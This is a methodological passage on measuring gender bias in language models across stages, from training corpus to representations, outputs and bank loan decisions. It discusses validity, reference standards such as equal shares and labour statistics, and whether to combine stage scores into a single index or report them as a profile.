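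Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the path from an idea to a number into four levels. For the bank, the broad idea might be unfairness to women in lending. An explicit definition could be that women who would repay are refused more often than men who would repay. The instrument is a set of records and a formula, and the measurement might be a gap of 0.05. Wallach and colleagues argue that CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet go from the broad idea to the instrument without an explicit definition. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

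A framework that spans several stages needs a definition of bias for each one. Van der Wal and colleagues treat bias in a dataset and bias in a model as separate constructs, and a gap in loan approvals is a third. On this view, scores from different stages measure different things, and a correlation between them tests whether one kind of bias helps to predict another.

Convergent validity is a measure's agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. It applies within a stage, where two likelihood tests of the association between women and debt should give similar results for the same model. Predictive validity is a measure's ability to predict something related to the construct that is not part of the measure. It applies between stages, where the likelihood score might predict the approval gap. Van der Wal and colleagues treat predictive validity as part of convergent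 validity because both involve checking correlations, but a framework for several stages has a reason to separate them.

Suppose two early tests correlate at only 0.1, and neither predicts approvals. The tests are probably faulty or measure different associations, so their failure to predict approvals isn't evidence about whether bias transfers. If they correlate at 0.8 and still don't predict approvals, fine-tuning may have overwritten the association, or the bank's task may not use it. In that case, the early measure could be valid even though it doesn't predict approvals.

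Agreement between measures is reassuring only if other evidence supports at least one of them. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Two tools that treat arrests as a record of crime would agree closely but share the same error, because some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest. Van der Wal and colleagues note that bias research has no accepted standard to check measures against. Planting a known amount of bias, as Schröder and colleagues did, is one way to create a standard, although a planted pattern may be simpler than one a model learns from ordinary text.

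A measure can also reflect something other than bias, most often general ability. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped answer 80 per cent of the time when it understands the question and guesses at random when it doesn't. The gap between the two answers is 60 points if the model understands every question, but 30 if it understands only half. Post-training that only taught the model to follow the question format could then appear to double its bias. Reporting accuracy on neutral questions in the same format at every checkpoint would reveal this.

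Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of a test's validity in one context does not carry over to another without being checked again. A test that gives sensible results for a base model therefore needs new checks after instruction tuning, and again inside the bank's product.

### Choosing a reference and keeping it

Bias can seem to grow from stage to stage when the reference is equal shares, but shrink when the reference is labour statistics. Suppose that women make up 90 per cent of the workers in an occupation, but 60 per cent of its mentions in the corpus, 70 per cent in the base model's stories and 90 per cent in the aligned model's.

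| Reference | Corpus | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Labour statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Equal shares, then labour statistics for the aligned model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Bias quadruples in the first row and disappears in the second, yet both rows describe the same numbers consistently. The third row does not, because its ideal changes halfway through, which makes the last stage look like a sudden success.

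The direction of a published bias result can also depend on the reference used. Chen and colleagues asked ten open-weight models explicit questions about the gender of people in 20 jobs done mostly by women. Each model's average probability for female answers was between 54.1 and 85.7 per cent. Every model therefore leaned towards women relative to an even split, but towards men relative to the American workforce, where women hold 89.2 per cent of these jobs on average.

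Equal shares are a suitable ideal for tasks that involve no real population, such as writing a story about an imaginary engineer. Sivakumar and colleagues adopt the related principle that a skew between groups signals a structural bias that needs correcting. Labour statistics suit tasks in which the model should describe the world accurately, such as estimating how many nurses are men. But these statistics include the effects of past discrimination, so a model that matched them perfectly would pass a test of realism while repeating a pattern that many people want to change.

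The occupational statistics are also less objective than they look. Gadhia and colleagues matched "scientist" to the official American category for all life, physical and social science occupations, which includes many different jobs. Chen and colleagues used figures from 2021 and Gadhia and colleagues used figures from 2025, so two studies can apply different standards to the same occupation. The statistics cover only one country and two genders. Van der Wal and colleagues add that they are an imperfect guide to stereotypes, since people may think of a job as male even if more women do it.

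One solution is to use the statistics without treating them as an ideal. Chen and colleagues used them only to select occupations and deliberately left the correct behaviour undefined. Thaler and colleagues scored outputs against equal shares and separately compared them with the workforce. Publishing the raw percentages at every stage would let readers compare them with either reference.

The same care is necessary when evaluating loan decisions. Demographic parity resembles the equal-shares reference, while equalized odds takes recorded repayment rates as given. A framework might have good reasons to use equal shares for the corpus and equalized odds for the loans, since only lending has outcomes to check against. But because the standard changed, a fall in bias between those two stages would have no clear meaning.

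### One index or a profile

A buyer can rank models with a single bias index. To build one, a researcher puts every stage's score on a common scale and takes a weighted average. The table shows three invented models, with scores from 0 (no bias) to 1.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Outputs | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decisions | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
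| Index with equal weights | 0.40 | **0.37** | 0.43 |
| Index with 60% on representations | **0.28** | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Index with 60% on decisions | 0.48 | 0.42 | **0.30** |

Each model ranks first under one set of weights, and the order of the models reverses between the last two rows, where the other two stages have a weight of 20 per cent each. A statistical test can't determine which weights are right, because the weights express how much each kind of bias matters.

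An index that weights scores equally still depends on a choice of weights, because scaling the scores implicitly weights them too. Suppose one model has a WEAT effect size of 0.4 and an approval gap of 0.15, and another has 1.2 and 0.05. Dividing each score by its theoretical maximum gives 0.20 and 0.15 for the first model, which average 0.175, and 0.60 and 0.05 for the second, which average 0.325. The index ranks the first model as less biased, although its approval gap is three times as large, because approval gaps in practice cover only a small part of their possible range.

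Averaging is also appropriate only if a good score at one stage can make up for a bad one at another. A woman whom the bank unfairly refuses gains nothing from the model's balanced word vectors. Jacobs and Wallach call the relevant test structural validity, meaning whether the formula combines its parts the way the construct does. Simple addition is hard to defend for stages that follow one another.

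Combining scores into an index is easier to justify within a stage than across stages. Several noisy tests of the same association give a more reliable score together than separately, just as a long exam is more reliable than a short one. Van der Wal and colleagues also favor building a measure from parts that most researchers accept, because people who disagree about what bias is can then choose different parts. They suggest checking whether the combined score predicts later harm better than its components do.

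The alternative is a profile, which reports each stage's score separately with its direction, reference and margin of error. A profile would show that model C has both the fairest decisions and the most biased representations, so the developer would know where to look. But buyers have to interpret the profile themselves, and a company can advertise whichever row looks best. With many scores, some differences will appear large by chance. A profile also does not rank the models unless one is better on every row.

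Combining similar tests within each stage but keeping the stages separate retains most of the benefits of combining scores and of reporting them separately. A bank that must choose one model can still set a rule before it sees the results. For example, it might reject any model whose approval gap or error gap exceeds a set limit, then use scores from the earlier stages to decide which of the remaining models needs closer monitoring. Such a rule involves value judgments as much as an index does, but they are explicit, and good scores elsewhere cannot offset unfair decisions.
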